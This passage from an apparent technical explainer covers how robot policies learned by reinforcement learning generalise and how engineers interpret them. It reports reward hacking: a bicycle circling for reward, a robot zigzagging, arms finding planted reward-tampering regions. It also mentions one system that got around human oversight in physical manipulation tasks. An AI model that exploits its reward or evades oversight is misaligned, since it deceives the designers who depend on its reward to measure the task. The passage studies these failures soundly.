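The difference of 0.02 equals two standard errors when n is 1,956, so the comparison needs about 2,000 rollouts of each policy. Even then, the measured difference would fall below 0.02 about half the time by chance. Reinforcement learning adjusts a single set of weights rather than comparing two finished policies, but a rare difference in reward gives it a similarly weak signal. A simulator can supply enough rollouts to make up for this, but a single real robot may not.

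If the dock and the sign are always together in training, the two policies earn the same return in every rollout, so no number of rollouts can distinguish them. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one rule. Which rule the robot learns may depend on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and how easy each cue is to detect. A light visible from across the room gives useful guidance earlier than the outline of a dock, so the robot may well be more likely to learn policy B.

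The engineers could tell the two policies apart by moving the sign. In ten rollouts with the sign at the far end of the room, policy A would reach the dock about nine times and policy B almost never. But the engineers would have to suspect the sign before they thought to move it, and the robot might instead be steering by the colour of the wall behind the dock, or by some mixture of cues that nobody has a name for.

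### When the coin moves

Researchers have created this situation on purpose in a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. An agent that blundered into obstacles would show a failure of capability instead.

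Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. Over 200 million steps, even a rare difference can have an effect. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese somewhere within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become only a rough guide to where the cheese was.

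A success rate can hide the problem. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13 per cent of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent. The difference is small, and the standard agent may have run into more coins only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Another agent in the same test, which continued to learn in the new levels without receiving any reward there, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

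Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The value function and the policy had learned from the same rewards, yet an engineer who read the value function correctly would still have predicted the policy's behavior wrongly.

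In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training rewards did not favour colour over shape. "Move right" and "go to yellow" are learned heuristics, patterns of behaviour that earned reward in training and that no designer wrote. These were simulated games played from images, so they show that the training method can produce such heuristics but not how often it does so in robots.

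### Varying the physics

Robot designers deliberately separate some cues, mainly to prepare a policy for the difference between a simulator and the real world. In domain randomisation, the simulator varies properties such as friction, mass and the delay between a command and the motor's response. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its sensor readings and pushed it every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to one metre per second. A policy that depends on one exact friction value will do badly with many of the simulated robots, so training weakens that dependence.

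Randomisation can also favour policies that infer hidden conditions. Suppose half the simulated floors are grippy and half are icy, and the sensors don't measure friction. Long strides earn a reward of 10 on a grippy floor and 0 on ice, where the robot falls. Short strides earn 6 on both. A policy with a fixed stride does best with short strides, for an average of 6. Another policy might start with short strides, compare the commanded movement with the actual movement, and lengthen its stride if the feet hold. It would earn nearly 10 on grippy floors and 6 on ice, for an average of almost 8. With enough training, the network may learn to estimate friction from its recent sensor readings, although no engineer wrote or asked for a friction estimator.

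Not every robot needs a policy with memory. Rudin and colleagues tried adding memory to help their policy deal with the motors' complicated behaviour, but its final performance did not improve. One cautious gait may have been good enough for all the conditions. The policy also received its previous action along with the current joint positions, so even a single observation contained a little history.

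Randomisation makes the policy less likely to depend on one particular floor. But it can also produce a policy that adapts, which is harder to predict from its current observation because the same joint angles can lead to a different command depending on what happened a second ago. Randomisation also doesn't determine how the policy depends on properties the engineers didn't think to vary.

### Reward without the task

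In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on its reward once conditions change. A robot can also score well while failing to do what its designers wanted, which is called reward hacking or reward exploitation. Researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute reported an early case in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. The potential-based shaping described in the previous section would have prevented this, because a full circle would have earned no net reward.

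A small Lego robot did something similar in 2004. It earned reward for staying on a marked path and could go forward, left or right. The designers expected it to follow the path round its bends. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating left and right turns, so it could go up and down the first straight stretch indefinitely. The designers fixed this by adding a reward for moving forward.

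In both cases the learned behaviour is easy to understand afterwards, and the designers could have predicted it from the reward if they had thought of it. Whether a robot will find a loophole can be much harder to predict. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this with planted loopholes. A simulated arm earns reward for reaching a target, but one region of its workspace works like a button that tampers with the reward. Random movements are very unlikely to reveal this, but the standard learning algorithm consistently found the loophole if the target happened to lie inside the region in one of the training episodes. To predict the result, an engineer would therefore need to know where the targets had been, as well as the reward and the algorithm.

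In the same work, a simulated legged robot had a faulty sensor. Whenever the robot was moving fast and its contact forces exceeded 400, it received a bonus reward of ten times the force. A learner that received this bonus did worse at the intended task than one that did not. The researchers planted these loopholes, so the results show what happens when one exists, but not how common they are.

The loophole can also be in the simulated physics. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a low-cost physical robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that policies in early experiments earned high rewards in simulation through behaviour that could not be reproduced on the real robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate everyday problems. To detect reward hacking, it recommends recording a measure of the real task separately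 from the reward. To detect simulator bugs, it recommends checking whether a hand-written policy can reproduce a physically impossible movement. Either check can reveal a problem without anyone having to understand the network.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from various kinds of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. They distinguish systems that exploit a flawed reward from systems that break a constraint their designers had assumed would hold. In one account, a system got around human oversight in physical manipulation tasks. They chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often training produces such behaviour. Learned reward models add the flaws described in the previous section.

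### Movements that nobody demonstrated

Unexpected behaviour can also be an improvement. The clearest recent cases come from VLAs trained first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. If a movement appears in none of the demonstrations, it probably came from the reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on demonstrations of a simulated robot moving a can to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. They call this "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut, and saw it again in a task of placing one object beside another. The success rate at moving the can rose from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent, although pushing may not account for all of the increase. The reward was 1 for a completed task regardless of method, so it did not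 favour grasping over pushing.

Li and colleagues had also made it easier for rare actions to spread. PPO's training objective usually gives no credit for raising an action's probability above 1.2 times its previous value in one round of updates, so for an action with a probability of 0.01, the credit stops at 0.012. They raised this limit to 1.28 and made the sampled actions more random. Each change improved the success rate on a set of long tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

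*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot that learned a new movement by trial and error. The researchers left a large VLA unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its proposed actions during the most delicate part of a task. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When plugging in an Ethernet cable, the original VLA often approached the port, backed away and tried again. After reinforcement learning, the robot usually pushed the connector in with one smooth motion. If that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly, a movement that none of the demonstrations had shown. Half of its attempts at the insertion were faster than every human-steered demonstration.

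Xu and colleagues explain that wiggling uses the give in the parts. This mechanical explanation is sensible, but it comes from people who watched the robot. The training signal contained only success or failure, and the discount factor made earlier success worth more. The explanation also doesn't identify what prompts the robot to wiggle. It could be the force on the arm, the camera's view of the connector or a lack of progress, and the robot's behaviour with a stiffer plug would depend on which it is.

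### What keeps learned behaviour familiar

Reinforcement learning is usually less unruly than these cases suggest, because designers heavily constrain what a robot learns. Rudin and colleagues penalised collisions and jerky movements, and rewarded long steps partly because they looked better. They also used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the robot improves. A copy of the robot that crossed its square of terrain started the next attempt on a harder one. Across the levels, stair height increased from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. A copy that covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required went back to an easier level.

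Other designers show the robot how to move. According to Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company rewarded its simulated humanoids for copying recorded human walking, because training might otherwise have produced a gait without heel strikes or a natural arm swing. Other reward terms covered speed, power use and recovery from pushes. The company ran the same network on ten of its robots without adjusting it for each one, but published no measurements of how closely they followed the human gait.

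Xu and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the small network's actions and those the VLA proposed. Removing this penalty reduced performance more than any other change they tested, so a constraint can help a robot learn as well as make it more predictable. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed completely when the starting model never succeeded, and barely helped when that model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The new movements apparently develop from things the model can already do at least occasionally.

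Trial and error often leads to familiar behaviour, even without an example to copy. Many learned four-legged gaits look like a trot, probably because legs, gravity and a penalty on effort leave few good ways to walk. Something similar happened in the game of Go. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own.

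A familiar gait helps an engineer predict how a robot will move in ordinary conditions. It helps less in predicting what the robot will do when it slips, because two policies with the same trot may detect a slip with different sensors and recover differently. Recordings of ordinary human walking also do not cover every stumble or shove, so a humanoid's recovery probably depends more on the other reward terms and on whatever happened to work in simulation.

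## What the network computes while the robot moves

Engineers can record a learned controller's activations, the numbers each layer produces for a given input, at every step of a walk. They can also change any of these numbers and see how the robot responds, which gives them more control than a neuroscientist usually has over an animal's brain. But deriving a rule that describes the controller's behavior from these recordings takes a lot of work, and researchers have only partly done it.

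### Why the weights do not spell out the rule

*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) studied a controller that is small by the standards of modern AI. Observations pass through a layer of 512 units, a layer of 256 and a recurrent layer of 128 memory cells. Twelve outputs set the torques at the joints of a simulated ANYmal. The connections between the first two layers have 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights. The recurrent layer has four sets of weights, each combining 256 incoming numbers with the layer's 128 previous outputs, which adds 4 × 128 × (256 + 128) = 196,608. The outputs add another 1,536. The total is about 330,000 weights, excluding the input layer.

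A single weight has no fixed meaning. If an engineer swaps two units in the 256-unit layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, 2,048 weights move to new places in the file, but the robot walks exactly as before.

The units don't have fixed meanings either. Suppose one unit's activation equals the robot's speed plus the slope of the ground, and another's equals the speed minus the slope. An activation of 0.7 in the first unit could mean a fast run on the flat or a slow walk uphill. Half the sum of the two activations gives the speed, and half their difference gives the slope. This is called a distributed representation, because each quantity is spread over more than one unit. An engineer can easily recover two known quantities from two units, but with 256 units the engineer doesn't know which sums to take or which quantities to look for.

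In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how tangled small policies are. They recorded a policy running and, for each neuron, fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the robot's state. Each route through the tree is a list of conditions, such as a thigh angle below one threshold and a shin speed above another, and they treated each list as a behaviour. For each behaviour, they compared how much information the best-matching and second-best neurons carry about it. The resulting score is near 1 when only one neuron identifies the behaviour, and near 0 when several identify it about equally well or none identifies it well.

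On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane, six network designs had average scores of 0.15 to 0.22 over five training runs each. A compact design called a neural circuit policy scored highest and needed the fewest routes per neuron, about four compared with nearly six for the others. Even this design was far from having one neuron per behaviour.

Some neurons were still quite readable. In one neural circuit policy, neuron 7 rose and fell with the phases of the gait, and its tree separated stance from flight mainly by the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin. Neuron 3 peaked when a foot touched down too early or the body began to flip forward. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. But the trees describe only when a neuron is active, not how its activity affects the legs. They also use only the robot's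 state at one moment, in variables that people chose beforehand, so they could miss a neuron that responds to something that happened a second earlier.

### How past observations stay in the network

A recurrent layer keeps a set of numbers, its recurrent state, from one step to the next. With hₜ for this state and oₜ for the observation, the layer computes

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Many robots use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which each cell has two numbers, one for longer-lasting memory and one for its current output. Rush and colleagues' controller has 128 cells, so its recurrent state consists of 256 numbers.

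A memory of one number, h, shows how this works. Suppose the update is h ← tanh(2h + o), where o is the current observation and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If h and o are both 0, h stays at 0. If a brief input moves h to 0.1 and o then returns to 0, h climbs through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 to about 0.96 and stays there. A brief input in the other direction takes h to about −0.96. Long afterwards, the sign of h still records the input's direction, although the current observation is 0 in both cases.

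The values 0, 0.96 and −0.96 are fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays the same. Near 0, each step doubles any small deviation, so the state moves away from 0. Near 0.96, each step shrinks a deviation to about a sixth of its size, so the state settles at 0.96. When the state has 256 numbers, a deviation can grow in some directions and shrink in others. The growth factors are the sizes of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the update responds to small changes. A fixed point is an attractor if every factor is below 1, and a saddle if some are below 1 and at least one is above 1.

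### Fixed points and pushes in a walking controller

Rush and colleagues used PPO to train two controllers of the same design. The algorithm traced the effect of the memory back over 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for one and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for the other. Both received random pushes during training. The researchers then shoved each simulated robot sideways as it walked, testing 100 copies at every strength and duration of shove. The 16-step controller reliably recovered from shoves of up to 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 times in the other. For the 4-step controller, the limits were 2.5 and 1.5. A third controller with no memory did better than the 4-step one, so memory alone did not make a robot robust.

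To find the fixed points, the researchers set the sensor inputs to zero, started from random recurrent states and adjusted each state to minimize how much the update changed it. The robust controller's three fixed points were two attractors with a saddle between them, much like the one-number memory. The fragile controller had seven: two attractors, four saddles and one on the border of stability. When they commanded the robots to stand still with all sensor inputs at zero, the robust controller's activity was nearly constant and the robot balanced in place. The fragile controller's activity kept moving, and the robot stepped on the spot.

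Fixed points describe the network with its input frozen, which never happens during a walk. To study the network while the robot walked, Rush and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of recordings varies most. If two activations always rise and fall together, for example, one direction describes both. The recurrent state traced one loop per stride in the plane of the two directions with the most variation.

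They then pushed the recurrent state rather than the body. A push along the direction in which the activity was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, and the activity returned to its usual loop in less than half a stride. The same push had hardly any effect when the activity was moving at right angles to it. A push along the fourth-strongest direction also had hardly any effect, even when it lined up with the activity there. These pushes are better evidence than recordings alone, because they show that the position on the loop influences when the legs move. Rush and colleagues point out that experiments on monkeys' brains found a similar pattern.

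The comparison of three fixed points with seven is weaker evidence. It rests on very few trained networks, all in simulation, and two controllers trained with identical settings but different random starting weights might also differ in their fixed points. Rush and colleagues write that fragile controllers have more saddles, but establishing this would require training perhaps dozens of each kind. Their result does show that engineers can find a compact description of a controller with hundreds of thousands of weights, but that description uses loops and attractors and doesn't refer to anything in the robot's surroundings.

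### Reading an object's size from a robot hand's memory

A probe starts from a named quantity and tests whether it can be read from the activations. A linear probe estimates it as a weighted sum,

ŷ = w · h + b

where a regression chooses the weights w and the constant b from recorded examples. The controller itself does not change. Engineers then test the probe on recordings it was not fitted to.

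In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) probed an LSTM policy that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to turn a cube in a robot hand. Training used domain randomisation, and the policy did not receive the cube's size or mass as input. Each probe predicted, from the recurrent state alone, whether a property was above or below its average. The probes were networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, so they could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

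At the start of an attempt, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand moved the Rubik's cube, their accuracy rose above 80 per cent for its size but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for its mass. Another policy, trained to reorient a plain block, carried more information about mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest this is because it tossed the block about, whereas the Rubik's cube policy moved more deliberately.

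They also had a probe choose between eight possible size ranges, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 3 bits if all eight are equally likely. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely options. The policy's memory therefore seems to contain only a rough estimate of size. For the block, accuracy also rose with the variety of the training, from 68 per cent for the policy with the least variation to 83 per cent for the one with the most.

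Akkaya and colleagues then tested interventions in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. Without an intervention, the average time per flip fell from over five seconds to about four, although the weights never changed. When they erased the recurrent state after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer and the times then fell again. When they kept the recurrent state but suddenly changed the physics, the hand failed more often than after an erasure, probably because the state still fitted the old physics and led to the wrong movements. The sudden change may also have upset the grip directly.

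They disabled a random joint in other trials. Failures rose sharply and then became rarer, but the hand never performed quite as well as one whose joint had been disabled from the start. These tests show that the policy uses its memory, but they don't show that it uses the size estimate in particular, because erasing the recurrent state removes everything in it.

### Terrain that the robot can only feel

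*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of memory in robots that climb stairs without cameras or any other way of measuring the ground ahead. The study used PPO to train LSTM controllers for a humanoid and a four-legged Go1. During training, an extra branch of the network had to reconstruct, for the next step, the robot's speed, its noise-free sensor readings and a height map of the nearby ground. The branch is not part of the deployed controller, and its estimates never feed into the commands.

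The reconstructions show how an estimate of the terrain forms. In one simulated climb, the humanoid's left foot struck the first stair with a horizontal force of 790 newtons. The reconstructed slope rose to 0.175 radian (10 degrees), while the true slope was about 0.3 radian (17 degrees). Then, 0.42 seconds after the first contact, further contacts by the right foot pushed the estimate too high, to above 0.5 radian. The estimate approached the true value about a second after the first contact, once the left foot stood on the first step, although no single observation in that second contained the slope.

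Pan and colleagues then froze the network and trained linear probes on three successive layers, including the last one before the commands. They trained one set of probes to predict the true quantities and another to predict the network's own reconstructions. The results for the humanoid's last layer are below. An R² of 1 means the probe was exactly right, and 0 means it did no better than always guessing the average.

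| Quantity | R² for the true value | R² for the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint speeds | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Slope ahead | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Height map | 0.54 | 0.92 |

On both robots, the probes predicted the reconstructed terrain more accurately than the true terrain. On the Go1, the R² for the reconstructed height map was 0.72, while for one true measure of the step's edge the probe did worse than guessing the average. An engineer who tests only for true quantities could therefore underestimate what the network contains. The robot may be responding to an inaccurate estimate of a stair, in which case the estimate predicts its next movement better than the real stair does.

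Part of this result is built in. The extra branch uses the same activations that feed the later layers, and training rewarded the network for making the reconstruction possible from them. The true height map also includes ground that the robot has not touched. Pan and colleagues accept that the reconstructions should be easy to read from the layer that feeds the branch. They treat the results from the last two layers as stronger evidence, because training adjusted those layers only to produce good commands. But even a layer with random weights passes on much of its input, so a comparison with an untrained version of those layers would strengthen the argument. Pan and colleagues also note that a good reconstruction does not mean that single activations match single physical quantities.

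Removing both kinds of reconstruction from training lowered the robot's reward and limited it to easier terrain. This suggests that the extra task of reconstruction helps the network learn, but it doesn't show that the finished controller uses its slope estimate to decide how high to lift a foot.

### Testing whether the robot uses what a probe can read

A probe can detect a quantity that has no effect on the robot's behavior. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ following the tilt of the body and h₂ following the brightness of the floor, and the motor command is 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can detect the brightness perfectly, but changing the brightness doesn't change the command. Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, but they carry plenty of information that has little effect on the output. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the quantity it was trained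 to predict. If a robot always slows down on slopes, a probe for slope might be detecting speed.

The test is to change the estimate inside the network and leave the world as it is. The smallest change to the activations that raises a linear probe's estimate by Δ is

h′ = h + Δw / |w|²

Suppose a slope probe has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two activations, and its output is 0.1 radian. Adding 0.12 to the first activation and 0.16 to the second raises the output to 0.3. The controller probably uses this slope estimate if the robot, still on flat ground, then lifts its feet as it would on a steeper slope, and changes of the same size in random directions don't have this effect. Researchers have made broadly similar changes inside VLAs, which learn mainly from demonstrations.

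Changing a network's activations to test whether it uses a quantity can give results that are hard to interpret. The direction that is best for reading the quantity may differ from the one the next layer responds to, and a large change can produce activations that never occur in normal operation. The next sensor readings also start to correct the false estimate within a few steps, so engineers should look at the commands immediately after the change as well as at the later walk. If neither changes, the controller may still use the quantity but get it elsewhere, such as directly from the sensors.

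In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) held chosen neurons at their average value over a normal stride, then shoved the simulated robot sideways for 80 milliseconds, usually with a force of 3.5 times its body weight. Holding a neuron at its average stops it from responding to the shove without giving it an unusual value, as setting it to zero might. If the robot recovers less often with certain neurons held, their response must have helped. The researchers used this method to identify recurrent neurons that were important for recovery, along with a quick hip reflex that helped the robot regain its balance.

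They also used the network's gradients to estimate how much each input or neuron contributed to a joint's command, multiplying each activation by the rate at which the command changes with it. In the example with the floor, this gives 3h₁ for the tilt and 0 for the brightness. This is much quicker than holding neurons one group at a time, but a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and a shove of 3.5 times body weight is a large one. Holding a neuron shows that it matters but not what it represents. To learn both, an engineer would have to combine the interventions with a probe.

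### What the body and the ground contribute

The network explains only part of a robot's movement. Pan and colleagues' policy, like Rudin and colleagues', sets joint targets, and a conventional controller that acts roughly like a damped spring turns them into torques. Suppose this spring supplies 50 newton-metres per radian. If a bump moves the knee 0.1 radian from its target, the spring pushes it back with 5 newton-metres before the network has received a new observation. Somebody watching might mistake this correction for a learned reflex and search the activations for it in vain. The controllers that Rush and colleagues studied set the torques directly, so they had no such spring.

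In the 2023 study, the robot kept walking when the researchers set the fragile controller's recurrent state to zero. They take this as a sign that the controller relied more on its sensors and less on its memory. If so, the rhythm of the walk comes from the closed loop of legs, sensors and network, and no part of the network needs to contain it alone.

Engineers can build a robot to depend on its body in this way. *Adaptive, Fast Walking in a Biped Robot under Neuronal Control and Learning* describes RunBot, a two-legged robot whose controller consists of reflexes rather than a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. The controller uses the legs' natural motion instead of planning or tracking a path for them. When thin books on the floor disturbed the robot, its gait soon returned to the normal cycle.

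It can be difficult to tell how much of a robot's movement comes from the network and how much comes from the body. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for phases in the gait of a HalfCheetah policy trained by reinforcement learning, with two layers of 256 units. They recorded five runs of 1,000 time steps and grouped similar states, choosing the number of groups that made the next group easiest to predict. They found ten phases, which the robot usually passed through in a fixed order, rarely staying in one for two consecutive time steps.

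The exception was phase 5, in which the robot rises into the air. It led 276 times to phase 0, which starts the next stride, and 244 times to phase 6, which starts a detour with an extra landing. Yasui and colleagues approximated the policy's torques within each phase as a sum of curves, one for each observed quantity. The fit's R² ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. In phase 5, the body's pitching speed contributed more to the torques before a detour than before a normal stride. The researchers conclude that the policy switches between the two according to this speed, and that it has acquired the phases internally.

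Their evidence does not quite support that claim, because they grouped states of the body and never examined the network's activations. This policy has no memory, so the network cannot store the phase from one step to the next. The robot's posture and speed carry that information instead, and the network receives them with each new observation. A body that is already pitching too fast may need an extra landing almost regardless of what the policy does.

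Engineers could test the two explanations separately. They could restart the simulation in phase 5 and falsify only the pitch-speed reading that the policy receives, leaving the body's motion unchanged. If the robot then takes the detour when it otherwise would not have, the policy's response to that reading is at least part of the cause. They could also change the body's actual pitching speed while the policy continues to receive the old reading. A detour in that case would come from the mechanics of the body rather than from the network.

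## Approximating a learned policy with one people can read

Engineers can also study a policy without looking inside the network. They can work out which inputs affected a single decision, or train a simpler controller to imitate the whole policy and read that instead. Both methods produce an explanation people can read, but it may not describe how the original policy works.

### Which inputs mattered to one decision

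To make a saliency map for a camera image, engineers can blur one small patch at a time, run the policy again and record how much the output changes. Suppose a robot arm's policy assigns a probability of 0.80 to closing the gripper. Blurring the cup might reduce this to 0.35, while blurring a lamp might leave it at 0.79. The map would then show the cup as bright and the lamp as dark.

A saliency map that highlights the cup doesn't prove that the arm closed its gripper because of it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested conclusions of this kind on agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. Saliency maps often highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. But when the researchers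 moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighted area did not reliably move with it. They concluded that saliency maps can be used to form hypotheses about an agent but not to establish causes.

Huber, Limmer and André's later study, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022), compared five ways of making the maps and found a more basic problem with one popular method. Its maps depended very little on the weights of the network's output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a value for each action, so they couldn't explain why the agent preferred one action to another. The researchers fixed this by measuring the effect of each change on one chosen action rather than on all the outputs together.

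Shapley values give each input a number instead of a colour. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payout is the policy's output. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give the standard formula for input i out of n:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every group C of inputs other than i, |C| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(C) is the expected output when only that group is known. The result is the average change in expected output when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

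Suppose the delivery robot is slowing down in a corridor, and its policy cuts the speed by 0.1 metres per second on average, by 0.3 given only the camera's reading, by 0.5 given only the laser's and by 0.9 given both. The camera adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The laser adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.9.

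The policy needs both readings to produce a command, so it is difficult to say what it would do "given only the camera's reading". Qian and colleagues follow earlier work and average the policy's output over the situations in which the robot normally gets that camera reading. This avoids feeding the policy impossible combinations, but it can assign value to a sensor that the policy doesn't use. Suppose the policy uses only the laser, and the camera's reading always reveals what the laser's will be. Then either reading alone is enough to predict the cut of 0.9, and each sensor gets a value of 0.4, even though covering the camera would change nothing. Thirty inputs also form more than a billion groups, so in practice engineers approximate the calculation.

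A third method explains a decision by its expected consequences. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into its terms and learn a separate action-value function for each one. The values for an action add up to its total value. Suppose a walking robot chooses between a long and a short step:

| Part of the reward | Long step | Short step | Difference |
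|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Energy | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Falling | −4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The short step has the higher total because it lowers the expected penalty for falling by 3.5, which outweighs the loss of 3 in progress. This explanation is useful if the robot picks its actions by comparing these values. A policy trained with PPO doesn't pick actions that way, so for such a robot the table shows what the short step is expected to achieve, not how the network chose it. The estimates may also be wrong.

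### Fitting a tree to the policy

Distillation covers the whole policy instead of one decision. Engineers train a simpler model to imitate the policy, often a decision tree in which each route ends at a leaf containing an action. The previous section's trees each described a single neuron, whereas a distilled tree can control the robot. Much of the later work builds on VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works like this:

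1. Run the policy and record each observation with the action the policy chose.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the observation.
3. Let the tree control the robot, usually in simulation, and record the observations it encounters.
4. Look up what the original policy would have done in each case, and add these pairs to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data, return to step 3, and keep the best tree after several rounds.

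Steps 3 and 4 come from an older imitation learning method called DAgger. They are necessary because a slightly inaccurate tree soon takes the robot into situations that the first recordings don't cover.

VIPER also accounts for how much value each mistake loses. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) describes this loss as the value of the best action minus the value of the tree's action. If pushing left is worth 10 and pushing right 9.9, pushing right loses 0.1. If the values are 10 and 2, it loses 8, so a small tree should use its few branches to get that decision right.

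This weighting requires a function that gives a value for every action, which many robot policies lack. DAgger also requires a policy that engineers can keep querying. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids the repeated queries by using a fixed set of recordings. It fits a linear policy to match the original's action probabilities, giving extra weight to actions with a large advantage. In its motivating example, buying and waiting are nearly equivalent for a trader most of the time, but most of the profit comes from a few moments when prices move sharply.

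Engineers can prove things about a controller as well as read it when it is a small tree. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees keeps a pole balanced on a cart and that another never loses a simplified version of the game Pong. These proofs apply to the tree and the equations of the simulated system, not to the neural network that the tree imitates.

### What 99 per cent agreement means

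Suppose a tree chooses the same action as the policy on 99 per cent of steps. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance that the tree matches the policy throughout is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 per cent. At 99.9 per cent agreement the chance is about 61 per cent, and for a 90 per cent chance the tree would have to match the policy on about 99.98 per cent of steps.

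How much this matters depends on what happens after a disagreement. If the robot always recovers, a ten-second run may look normal despite containing five wrong actions on average. If the first wrong action takes the robot somewhere the tree can't handle, the tree follows the policy for only about two seconds on average. Real errors also tend to cluster in difficult moments, such as a stumble, rather than occur independently. More runs may therefore be free of errors than the calculation suggests, but the remaining runs may contain many errors at the worst time.

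Agreement on actions also doesn't guarantee a similar return. Qian and colleagues distilled a policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. A decision tree matched the policy's action in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of the policy's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, matched it in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of its return. The original policy was weak, which left room for improvement. An engineer who wants a better lander would do better with the logistic regression, but because it earns nearly twice the original's return, it must behave differently and is a doubtful guide to how the original works.

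Even a tree with the same actions and the same return as the policy may use different inputs. If the charging robot's policy steers by the lit sign, and the sign is always beside the dock, a tree that uses the dock's position could imitate the policy perfectly. Engineers reading the tree would wrongly conclude that the robot looks for the dock. Step 3 would not reveal the mistake, because it only collects new observations from rooms where the sign and the dock are together.

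### How small the readable versions can be

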